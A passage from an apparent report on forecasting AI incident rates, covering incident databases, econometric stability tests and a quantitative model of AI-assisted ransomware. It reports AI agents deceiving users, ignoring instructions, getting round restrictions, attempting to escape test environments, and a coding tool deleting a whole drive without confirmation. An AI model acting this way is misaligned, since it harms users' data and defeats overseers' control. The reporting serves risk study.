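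People in the industry disagree about how well fixes will work. According to Mills, some at OpenAI regard the hack by its agents as a one-off, partly because the company has improved its controls. Other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since models find techniques that no human had thought of. Forecasters can reasonably remove a type of incident from the forecast only if the fix removes something that every way of causing the incident requires. For example, withdrawing an agent's permission to delete files is enough, but blocking one deletion command leaves the agent other ways to delete them.

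### People who report incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the UK, looks for posts on X in which people describe AI systems deceiving them, ignoring instructions or getting round restrictions. *Scheming in the wild* reports that between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the researchers collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

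| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

If the posts that passed the first filter are a fair measure of attention, attention explains a factor of 1.7 and leaves a factor of 2.9 unexplained. The researchers say the rest could come from models misbehaving more, greater use of agents or people posting better evidence. They had no measure of agent use, so the factor of 2.9 cannot be treated as growth in the harm rate. The count is also sensitive to small changes in scoring, because 516 of the 698 incidents only just reached the threshold of 5.

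A much faster rise in the Observatory's count made headlines in August. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 cases for June and 306 for July, an increase of 94%, and a total of 1,664 for the year so far. If that total runs to the end of July, January to May had 1,200 cases, or 240 a month. June was therefore unusually low, and July was only about level with the 319 cases from 9 February to 12 March. Extending the doubling into August would have meant treating a recovery from a low month as a continuing trend.

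InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the latest two months set records and that the share of more serious cases grew. Given the figures above, June cannot have been a record month unless the Observatory has changed how it counts. The growing share of serious cases is some evidence against the explanation that people are simply posting more, since that would probably add mostly minor cases. Still, the Observatory says its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to talk about problems.

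Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work. A case is recorded only if someone notices the behaviour, thinks it important and posts about it, so the Observatory expects its count to be too low. As agents spread to offices where few people read logs or use X, the share of cases that get recorded could fall further. The count might then level off while harm continued to grow.

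One record can also be a source for another. The OECD's monitor turned the July findings of 306 cases into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which its software classified as an incident. An analyst who combined the two records would count the same events twice.

In late September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That is more than ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but the two figures measure different things. The episodes include failed attempts and come from internal tests as well as real use. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm.

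The total number of escape attempts depends heavily on how many tests are run. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial experiment in which escape was the only way to solve the task. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and twice as many runs would produce 20,000 from the same model. According to Mills, companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more.

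Most of the jump in known episodes therefore came from searching, because the review uncovered a backlog from previous months. Adding that backlog to September's count would be wrong. It is less clear how much searching contributed to the Observatory's July figures. A fairer comparison would use the same search terms and scoring model for both months and divide each count by the number of people using agents. Until someone makes that comparison, forecasters should investigate the July increase but leave the growth rate out of the forecast.

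### Judging whether an incident applies to a new product

Forecasters often have to decide whether an incident involving one product is relevant to another. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) introduces a tool to help with this. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. The language model GPT-4o described each incident and product by eight features: technology, type of model, field of use, deployment setting, scale, users, mode of interaction and kind of output.

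GPT-4o also rated how relevant the incident was to the product in 50,000 pairs. Tang and colleagues used 40,000 of these pairs to train a simpler model to predict the ratings:

**relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × text similarity + b)**

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 otherwise. The weights β set how much each match counts, b is a constant, and the function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Sharing a technology had the largest weight, 1.178, which multiplies score/(1 − score) by about 3.2. The tool shows users the five incidents with the highest scores, along with a scenario of how something similar could happen to their product.

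To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared it with one based only on how similar the descriptions were. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the new ranking in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. When they repeated the test on 150 products from the following twenty months without retraining the model, GPT-4o chose the new ranking 85% of the time. This is encouraging because the mix of products had changed a lot, with autonomous agents growing from 1% to 18% of the products.

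GPT-4o supplied the features, the training ratings and the verdicts. The authors checked 50 comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. Neither test measured whether similar incidents later happened to the products, so the score can help find cases worth reading but should not be treated as a probability.

One of the tool's better suggestions was for Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts. The tool recommended a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The products have little in common, but both hold private data that another user might see by mistake. The text-based ranking had suggested for Fryda a dispute about the images that Adobe used to train its Firefly image generator.

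Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people to use the tool, all of them graduate students or researchers with recent practical experience of AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, explored the recommended incidents and revised the diagram. The sessions took up to two hours. The participants wanted to know several things that the eight features left out:

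- who could be harmed besides the users, especially children, older people and marginalised groups
- which country's laws applied
- which safeguards the product already had, and whether further ones were feasible
- what data it collected, where the data came from and who could see it
- how a failure would spread and turn into harm

One participant pointed out that an incident about missing consent would not apply to a company that had already obtained informed consent. They also called consent a moving target because products change. An incident that seems irrelevant at launch can become relevant later.

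From these comments, Tang and colleagues derived 13 more features and retrained the model, which then won 91% of comparisons with the text-based ranking. Some of that gain may come from the judge's criteria, which they had also rewritten to reflect the participants' concerns. Participants rated their own revised plans more highly, but there was no control group and nobody else assessed the plans. The weights also need careful interpretation because the model learned them from GPT-4o's relevance ratings. As a result, country has a weight of only 0.087, although participants stressed it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording that a safeguard exists does not show whether it would interrupt a particular failure.

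To learn from a past incident, a forecaster can ask which circumstances made the failure possible, whether the new product shares them, and what would prevent a similar outcome. The forecaster should also ask whether the answers will still hold after wider deployment. *Scheming in the wild* describes a user who asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache. The tool deleted the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs and client work, without asking for confirmation. A forecaster could apply these questions to that case if a company were about to launch a bookkeeping agent for small businesses that can delete duplicate invoices.

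| Condition in the Antigravity case | Bookkeeping agent at launch | Possible change after wider deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misread an instruction | Could happen here too | New users give vaguer instructions |
| It could delete everything on the drive | It can reach only the accounts folder | Users grant more access to save time |
| It did not ask for confirmation | It asks every time | Users approve without reading |
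| The files may have been lost for good | The company keeps deleted files for 30 days | The company shortens this period to cut storage costs |

At launch, the bookkeeping agent shares only one of the four conditions, so the Antigravity case is weak evidence that the agent's users will lose their files. Wider deployment could introduce the other three. The 30-day copies are the most important safeguard to monitor, because they protect users even if the agent misreads an instruction, has too much access and gets approval from someone who did not read the request.

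## Testing whether a past relation survives a change

Past changes provide some evidence of how much a fitted relation will shift when the causes behind it change, which a list of those causes does not. If the link between a system's errors and the harm they do stayed the same when the developer last released a new model, a forecaster has some reason to rely on it at the next release. Economists have a formal test for this kind of stability, but they have disagreed for decades about what its results mean.

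### The super exogeneity test

Engle, Hendry and Richard introduced the idea behind the test in 1983. An analyst with data on an outcome y and its inputs z can split the process that produced them into two parts:

**probability of y and z = probability of y given z × probability of z**

The analyst wants to use the probability of y given z, for example how many harms follow from a given number of errors. The probability of z describes how the inputs behave, such as how often the system makes errors. Super exogeneity means that the probability of y given z stays the same when the probability of z changes. No relation can survive every possible change, so a claim of super exogeneity covers only a limited class of changes.

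Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, test for it in four steps:

1. Fit a model of the outcome given its inputs.
2. Fit a separate model of each input, using past values.
3. Find the dates at which an input moved in a way that its model cannot explain.
4. Add a marker for each of those dates to the outcome model. If the markers improve the fit by more than chance would, the relation shifted when the inputs did, and the analyst rejects super exogeneity.

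For the third step, their software gives every observation its own marker, tests the markers in batches and keeps those that are statistically significant, so the analyst does not need to know in advance when the breaks occurred.

In the earlier insurance example, the system made about 20 errors per 1,000 tasks before the upgrade, and the number of harms was 0.2 times the number of errors. The upgrade cut errors to 10, so the third step marks the months after it. The old relation predicts 2 harms per 1,000 tasks for those months, but there were 6 because the company checked less. Each marker therefore gets a value of about 4, and the relation fails the test. If a contract had kept checking at 80%, there would have been 2 harms, the markers would have been close to zero, and the relation would have passed.

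Without the upgrade, the company could not have answered the question from its data, because the usual error rate had never changed before. The test uses the actual inputs, unlike a backtest of a full forecast, so a bad guess about future use does not count against the relation.

The test is much better at detecting changes in averages than detecting other changes. Hendry and Santos simulated 100 periods of a system with two variables and changed it after the 75th. In one experiment they altered every coefficient by far more than would be likely in a real economy, but kept the long-run averages the same. A standard test for breaks detected the change in fewer than 13% of runs. When they made a much smaller change that moved the averages, the test detected it almost every time. An incident relation could also change without moving the average, for instance if staff began to check more in busy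 months and less in quiet ones.

A more basic limit is that the data contain only past changes. Analysts can show that a relation broke down under one of those changes, but Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, quotes Engle, Hendry and Richard's own view that stability under all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted". A relation that held through three model upgrades may still fail at the fourth, or when a new kind of customer starts using the system.

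### What economists found

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched a large citation index for every article that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and recorded what evidence each gave. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also applied the super exogeneity test to the demand for money in the UK. The relation passed, and they cite numerous other studies with similar results.

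Part of the reason was that careful formal tests were hard to find, as Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) note in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, citing the same review. The tests that did exist may also have been too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique mattered a great deal and applied the super exogeneity test to the data. The test could not detect the problem in small samples. If that result carries over to real economies, many of the relations that passed may have shifted undetected.

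In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, a 2002 working paper published in a journal in 2005, Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model described the real economy poorly and that few economists still used the relations Lindé had tested with it. In Rudebusch's own simulations, households and firms looked ahead to varying degrees, and the central bank changed its policy halfway through by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had around 1980. Each simulation produced 120 quarters of data before the change and 120 after. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model that used only past values and tested whether its coefficients had shifted.

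The test, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, detected the shift in about 6% of simulations in the median case and 16% at most. Taken alone, these low rates would support Lindé's complaint that such tests are weak, but Rudebusch attributed them to how little the shift in policy changed the coefficients. The average coefficients were similar under each policy. One measure of how long inflation persists, for example, varied by between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on how far ahead people looked.

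Rudebusch defended the power of such tests by pointing out that they had rejected the stability of other models, including some built to meet Lucas's objection. But a test that catches large shifts in one model may still miss moderate shifts in another, so the comparison of coefficients is better evidence, although it depends on the simulated economy being realistic. Rudebusch also warned that a model that survived past policy shifts might not suit policies outside historical experience.

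The usual tests assume that the random errors around a relation are equally large before and after the change. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that real shifts in the coefficients are harder to detect when this assumption is wrong. In their simulations, the change in US policy also made the economy less volatile, and the errors in the output and inflation equations shrank by about half.

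| Equation | Quarters before and after | Detected by the usual test | Detected after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 82 and 61 | 9% | 46% |
| Inflation | 150 and 150 | 15% | 76% |
| Output | 82 and 61 | 2% | 11% |
| Output | 150 and 150 | 3% | 11% |

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to real US data from 1960 to 2005. The usual test showed no significant shift in output or inflation, but the corrected test showed a shift in output, which they dated to 1983, and one in inflation, which they dated to 1981.

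The disagreement is partly about what the Federal Reserve did. Lubik and Surico assumed that before 1980 it responded so weakly to inflation that people's expectations were not anchored. Rudebusch had adjusted the estimated policies to exclude this case, because the simulated economy would otherwise have been unstable. When Lubik and Surico simulated a milder change, with a firm response in both periods, even the corrected test detected the shift in inflation only 23% of the time. Both sides' results suggest that the estimated size of a shift, with its margin of error, is more useful to a forecaster than whether a relation passed or failed the test.

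### Do models of behaviour hold up better?

As a remedy, Lucas proposed modeling people's decisions and expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) tested whether such forward-looking models were more stable. They used quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997 and looked for shifts at dates when the Federal Reserve had changed its procedures or its chair, starting with 1979. They found no significant shift at any of these dates in the backward-looking model, which used only past inflation, output and interest rates. Their tests rejected the stability of the simplest forward-looking model, with p-values below one in ten million, and of a more flexible version, though less decisively.

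The simplest model failed entirely because of shifts in the average levels of inflation and output, the kind of change that tests detect most easily. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the change from the data, the backward-looking model also failed, with a p-value of 0.019. Their results show that a model based on a theory of behaviour needs the same testing as any other, but not that models without expectations are safe.

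A relation can also survive because people never needed to change their behaviour. Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, argue that sensible people may choose rules that work under a wide range of policies, and can keep them when policy changes within that range. They accept that their argument is theoretical and that only evidence can show how often people do this. An AI operator that checks a fixed share of outputs whatever the error rate would fit their description.

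McLeay and Tenreyro (2020) raise a problem that can go unnoticed when a relation passes a test. In many countries the Phillips curve now looks almost flat, as if inflation hardly responded to unemployment or output. According to Vansteenberghe, they attribute this to successful policy. A central bank that counteracts every rise in inflation removes the pattern an analyst would need to see. Vansteenberghe regards the flattening as an example of the Lucas critique.

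The same thing could happen with incidents. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month to rob payment agents and 10% succeed. Attempts then double to 2,000, and the developer tightens its filters until only 5% succeed. Thefts stay at 100 a month, so an analyst would conclude that attempts have no effect on thefts. This conclusion would pass the super exogeneity test, because the number of attempts changed and the flat relation held. But if the developer later cut the team that maintains the filters and the success rate returned to 10%, thefts would double to 200. The analyst had tested the relation against a change in attempts, but not against a change in how the developer responds to them.

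### Applying the test to incidents

For an incident series, the outcome model can be a count regression with one added term:

**log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × error rate + c × after**

"After" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. If c is zero, the old relation still holds. If c is 0.26, there are 30% more incidents than the old relation predicts for the same exposure and error rate. A count regression also lets the variance change with the expected count, which avoids the problem that Lubik and Surico found.

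The inputs should come from sources other than the incident record. Besides exposure and the error rate, useful inputs include the share of new users and the number of attempted attacks. An input is unsuitable if it responds to incidents within the same period. For example, if a crash early in the month leads a company to take its driverless cars off the road, that month's crash rate looks high partly because the crash reduced the mileage. The number of internet searches has a similar problem, since a shocking incident makes people search.

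The analyst also needs a dated change that moved at least one input.

| Dated change | What it moves | What a shift in the relation may mean | What could mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a more accurate model | Error rate | Operators check less | The developer rushed out the release after a run of incidents |
| Launch in a new country | Exposure and mix of users | New users are less careful, or more careful | Local journalists cover AI failures differently |
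| Law that makes operators pay for errors | Cost of an error to the operator | Operators check more | Publicity about the law leads more victims to report |

A scheduled release provides a better test than an emergency one, because developers tend to issue emergency fixes after unusually bad months, and the next month would probably have been better even without the fix. A law that changes only reporting duties provides a test of the recording share but not the harm rate.

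The analyst should take the date of the change from release notes or the text of the law before looking at the incident counts, because testing ten independent dates at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The breaks researchers have found in the driverless-car record are in the incident counts, so changes in mileage could explain them even if the relation stayed the same.

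Staggered launches help to separate the effect of a launch from everything else that happens at the same time. Suppose a developer opens its payment agent to small firms in Canada in March and in Australia in September. In the six months after March, incidents per million payments rise from 10 to 15 in Canada and from 10 to 12 in Australia. Both countries received the same model updates, so the analyst attributes the 20% rise in Australia to shared causes and divides it out:

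**(15 / 10) / (12 / 10) = 1.25**

The Canadian launch therefore seems to have raised the rate by 25%, half the increase in the Canadian figures alone. If Australia's rate rises by a similar proportion after September, relative to the rate in a third country that has not yet launched, the forecaster has better evidence for forecasting the effect of the next launch.

This comparison of staggered launches fails if the developer starts with the countries where it expects the least trouble, because the later countries will differ from the earlier ones. It also misses adaptation that depends on total use. If the Canadian launch makes it worthwhile for fraudsters to develop a new attack, they can use it in Australia the same week. The attack then raises the rate in both countries, so the analyst divides out its effect along with those of other shared causes. Much of the harm from wider deployment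 may come from this kind of adaptation.

### How often the test misses a real change

Suppose a record contains 40 incidents from the year before a change. Exposure then stays the same but the rate of incidents rises by 30%, so the expected count for the following year is 52. To test for a change, the analyst compares the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts with its standard error:

**log(52/40) = 0.262**

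**standard error = √(1/40 + 1/52) = 0.210**

The true rise of 30% in the rate equals 1.25 standard errors. At the 5% level, the analyst declares a change only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because the estimate varies by chance, it is that far from zero only about 24% of the time. The relation therefore passes the test about three times out of four, even though the rate has risen.

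Larger counts reduce the standard error, which makes the rise easier to detect. The last column below allows for clusters of incidents by using the negative binomial model from the earlier discussion of trends, with α = 0.05 for each year's count.

| Incidents before | Expected after | Standard error | Chance of detection | Chance if incidents cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 0.210 | 24% | 11% |
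| 200 | 260 | 0.094 | 80% | 12% |
| 400 | 520 | 0.067 | 98% | 13% |

Ten times as many incidents raise the chance of detection from 24% to 98% if incidents are independent, but hardly raise it if they cluster. With α = 0.05, an election or a burst of media interest typically moves a whole year's count by about 22%, however many incidents that year contains. One year before the change and one year after therefore amount to only two observations, so the analyst needs more years, or more places that do not share the same clusters.

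Staggered launches can provide places for comparison, but each comparison adds uncertainty. Suppose the launch country goes from 40 incidents to an expected 52, while the expected number in the comparison country is 40 in both periods. Even if incidents don't cluster, adding the comparison country lowers the chance of detecting the rise from 24% to 14%, because the calculation includes random variation in four counts instead of two. Five independent pairs of countries would raise the chance to about 48%.

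Most existing records are at the low end of this range. The AI Incident Database held only 75 driverless-car incidents from more than ten years, fewer than the 92 in the smallest example above. The full database has far more incidents, but combining wrongful arrests, deepfakes and car crashes tests a relation that nobody has reason to expect. For a narrow type of incident and a single dated change, 40 incidents on each side of the change would be a good sample.

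If the share of harms that get recorded falls as the harm rate rises, the two changes can cancel out, and larger counts do not fix this. Passing the test therefore means only that the recorded count stayed stable for a given exposure.

### What a passed test is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often the relation would have passed anyway. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the rate has stayed the same and that it has risen by 30%. A stable relation passes 95% of the time. With 40 incidents before the change, an unstable one passes 76% of the time, so after a pass the probability that the relation is stable is

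**0.95 / (0.95 + 0.76) = 56%**

The forecaster has learned very little. With 400 incidents and no clusters, the same calculation gives about 98%. That would be a good reason to keep using the relation in similar conditions.

Reporting a range for the change in the incident rate is more useful than reporting only that the old relation passed the test. If the record contains 40 incidents in the year before the deployment change and 40 in the year after, with equal exposure, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 55%. This result makes a doubling unlikely but doesn't rule out a rise of 50%. A forecaster who expects 100 incidents under the old relation should therefore allow for an expected number between 65 and 155, before adding the usual chance variation. With 400 incidents in each year, the interval would narrow to between a fall of 13% and a rise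 of 15%.

Even poor data can show that a past relation has clearly failed. In the figures from Trout and colleagues, recorded incidents grew so much more slowly than business spending on AI models that no power calculation is needed to reject the idea that the two rise in proportion. A forecaster therefore has good reason not to multiply last year's count by the expected growth in spending.

For most narrower relations, current records contain too few incidents for passing the test to justify much confidence. Even a pass based on several hundred incidents would support using the relation only for changes like those already in the data. If a payment agent's harm rate held steady when its users grew from 1,000 firms to 2,000, the forecaster can reasonably use that rate for 3,000 similar firms, but not for 100,000, because fraudsters would then have much more to gain.

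## Building a model of the causes

To forecast behaviour at a scale that past records do not cover, a forecaster can build a structural model, which describes the decisions that produced the past relation. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose the decision or mechanism that wider deployment is most likely to change.
2. Name the parameters that should stay fixed when it changes.
3. Find data that pin those parameters down.
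4. Recompute people's behaviour, and then the harm, under the new deployment.

Economists call the third step structural estimation. The model should explain the links between use and harm that would alter the forecast most if they changed. The forecaster can use measured rates for the rest.

### The insurance company as a model

In the earlier insurance example, the company chose to check a share pL/c of outputs, where p is the error rate, L = $20 the loss per harmful error and c = $0.50 the cost parameter for checks. Since L/c is 40, the harm rate is

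**p(1 − 40p)**

for error rates up to 2.5%, the point at which the company checks everything.

An outsider may not know L or c but can calculate their ratio from one period with a known error rate and harm rate. If 20 errors per 1,000 tasks led to 4 harms, staff caught 80% of the errors, and dividing 0.8 by the error rate of 0.02 gives a ratio of 40.

An incident record makes this harder because it contains only a share s of the harms. If r stands for L/c, the recorded rate is s × p(1 − rp). Determining both s and r takes data from two periods with the same recording share. For example, the record might show 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks at an error rate of 2%, and 3 at an error rate of 1.5%. Only s = 0.5 and r = 40 fit both figures. The model then predicts 3 recorded incidents per 1,000 tasks at an error rate of 1%, which can be tested against a third period. A very different figure would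 mean that the company chooses its checks in some other way, or that the recording share has changed.

The table compares the model with a straight line through the true harm rates at 2% and 1.5%.

| Error rate | Share checked | Harms per 1,000 tasks (model) | Harms per 1,000 tasks (line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5% | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| 1.25% | 50% | 6.25 | 7 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 | 8 |
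| 0.5% | 20% | 4 | 10 |

As the system's error rate falls to 1.25%, the harm rate rises because the company cuts its checks so much. Below 1.25%, harm falls because there are fewer errors left to miss. The line, however, keeps rising and predicts 10 harms per 1,000 tasks at an error rate of 0.5%, which is impossible because the system makes only 5 errors per 1,000 tasks at that rate.

The peak follows from the assumption that the company balances the cost of checks against the cost of errors, but other assumptions fit the same two data points. For example, the company may have cut its staff in the month of the first improvement, and checks may have fallen from 80% to 60% for that reason alone. If they then stayed at 60%, the harm rate at an error rate of 0.5% would be 2 per 1,000, half the model's forecast. To decide between the two explanations, the forecaster needs to find out why the company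 reduced its checks, for instance from its staffing plans or interviews with managers.

### Marschak's maxim

The forecast required only the ratio L/c. The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that answering a given policy question often requires only a combination of a model's parameters, a principle now known as Marschak's maxim. Applying it can save a lot of work, because a combination may be easy to estimate even when the individual parameters are not.

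Which combination of parameters the forecaster needs to know depends on the question. If a new law doubles the company's loss from each harmful error, the ratio L/c rises from 40 to 80 whatever L and c are. But if the law instead adds a fine of $10 per error, the forecaster needs to know L itself. With L = $20 and c = $0.50, the ratio rises to 60. With L = $40 and c = $1, which would have produced the same checks in the past, it rises only to 50. At an error rate of 1%, the harm rate would be 4 per 1,000 in the first case and 5 per 1,000 in the second. The forecaster cannot distinguish the two cases from past incident rates, but could do so from the company's records of settlement payments.

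Answering a question about the company's profits would also require both parameters, but someone who only wants to know how many claims will go wrong can ignore them.

### When a fixed parameter moves

Some of the forward-looking economic models described earlier failed stability tests, so a parameter can change even when a theory treats it as fixed. In the insurance example, a developer might sell a tool that highlights the passages most likely to contain errors. If the tool halves c to $0.25, L/c rises to 80. At an error rate of 1%, the company checks 80% of outputs instead of 40%, and the harm rate falls from 6 to 2 per 1,000. A forecaster who kept c at $0.50 would predict three times the actual harm.

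Wider deployment makes such a change more likely, because a checking tool is more profitable to develop when thousands of companies might buy it. L could also change, for example if customers learn to sue over AI errors. For each parameter, the forecaster should therefore ask who could change it and whether deployment gives them a reason to. If no data can answer these questions, the forecast can cover a range. At an error rate of 1%, values of c between $0.25 and $0.50 give between 2 and 6 harms per 1,000 tasks.

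### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

Regulators have begun to ask for quantitative models of AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on which methods qualify. Their open questions include how to validate a model and how to track its assumptions.

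The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the most detailed attempts. Its general method, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out, breaks a scenario into measurable steps and gives each a number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model has the same form:

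**expected annual damage = number of attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success**

One of the nine deals with criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage such groups would do without useful help from AI.

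To estimate the number of groups, they started with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups. They also assumed that 40% of the groups target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these in turn get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to 10.

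For attempts, three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 per group per year, and they settled on 200. The chance of success is a product, because an attacker has to complete every step. The estimates include 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading through the network. All the steps together give 6.4%. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery, plus an average ransom of $165,000, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The result is

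**10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test problem. The problems came from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking competition tasks) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Because each expert had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight scenarios. They prompted the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of expert. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared with the experts'.

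| Most likely value | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

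The AI columns show the language model's estimates. To combine them, a computer picks one simulated expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely annual damage is about $103 million, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves the hardest tasks, it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

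The $102 million figure multiplies single best guesses, while the $103 million figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI made almost no difference. The ranges express uncertainty about the average annual damage, so they are not prediction intervals for any particular year.

### What supports the ransomware estimate

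Murray and colleagues made two rough checks on the baseline. First, the model implies that each group collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which leaves each member about $150,000 after costs. They considered this plausible for criminals who could otherwise earn around $30,000 in a legitimate security job in Russia. Second, they scaled the ransom income up to the roughly 3,000 people they believed were in the business. This gives $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024.

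These checks could reveal a hundredfold error but probably not a threefold one. The second check is not fully independent, because its 3,000 people come from the same assumptions as the 10 groups. The number of successful attacks is also uncertain. At 200 attempts a year and a 6.4% chance of success, each group succeeds about 13 times a year. One source for the number of attempts suggests about three victims a year per affiliate of the ransomware gang LockBit. If an affiliate is a whole group, the model has about four times as many successes as it should. If an affiliate is one person, a ten-person group would have about 30 victims a year, and the model has less than half as many as it should.

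A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and another checked the language model's estimates for implausible values. For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 15% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total damage than the language model did. Nobody has yet compared the risk model's output with later losses, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

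They think the models are more useful for comparisons, and Marschak's maxim helps to explain why. If there are really 20 groups instead of 10, the damage doubles both with and without AI, but the ratio between the two stays the same. A forecaster who only wants the proportional effect of AI can therefore tolerate large errors in the baseline. The ratios can still be unreliable, though. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

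For a forecast of wider deployment, the model's largest gap is that it leaves out how defenders would react. The chance of spreading through a network depends on how companies set up their networks, and the share of victims who pay depends on their backups. Companies can change both, so both belong to θ in Lucas's terms. Murray and colleagues left these reactions out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they note that the models could include such reactions. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, says that advanced AI also strengthens cyber defence, although the costs may favour attackers. If companies reacted by cutting the chance of success at each of two steps by a fifth, the overall chance of success would fall from 6.4% to 4.1%, and the baseline damage from $102 million to about $66 million.

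Breaking a scenario into steps therefore doesn't by itself answer the Lucas critique. To answer it, the model would have to calculate how much security a company buys at a given level of threat, much as the insurance company chose its checks. It could also calculate how many criminals a given profit attracts, instead of relying on experts' estimates.

The AI capability that feeds into the model is also hard to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it by the length, in human expert time, of the cyber tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second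 by 5.9, so two forecasters who agreed on everything else in the ransomware model could still disagree widely about next year's damage.

Experiments could replace some of the experts' guesses. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one on hacking. Such a study can measure the chance of completing a step with today's AI, but it can't test systems that don't exist yet or measure how many criminals would take up ransomware.

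Some researchers instead ask experts how wide deployment would change the risk. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports expert estimates of the damage from malicious programs that use AI to spread by themselves. When experts assumed that the capability to make these programs became widely available, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. These estimates address the forecaster's question more closely than a benchmark score does, but each combines an expert's views on attackers, defenders and AI companies in one number. If an estimate turned out wrong, it would be hard to tell which of those views was at fault. The sample was also small.

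### Structural and learned models under new policies

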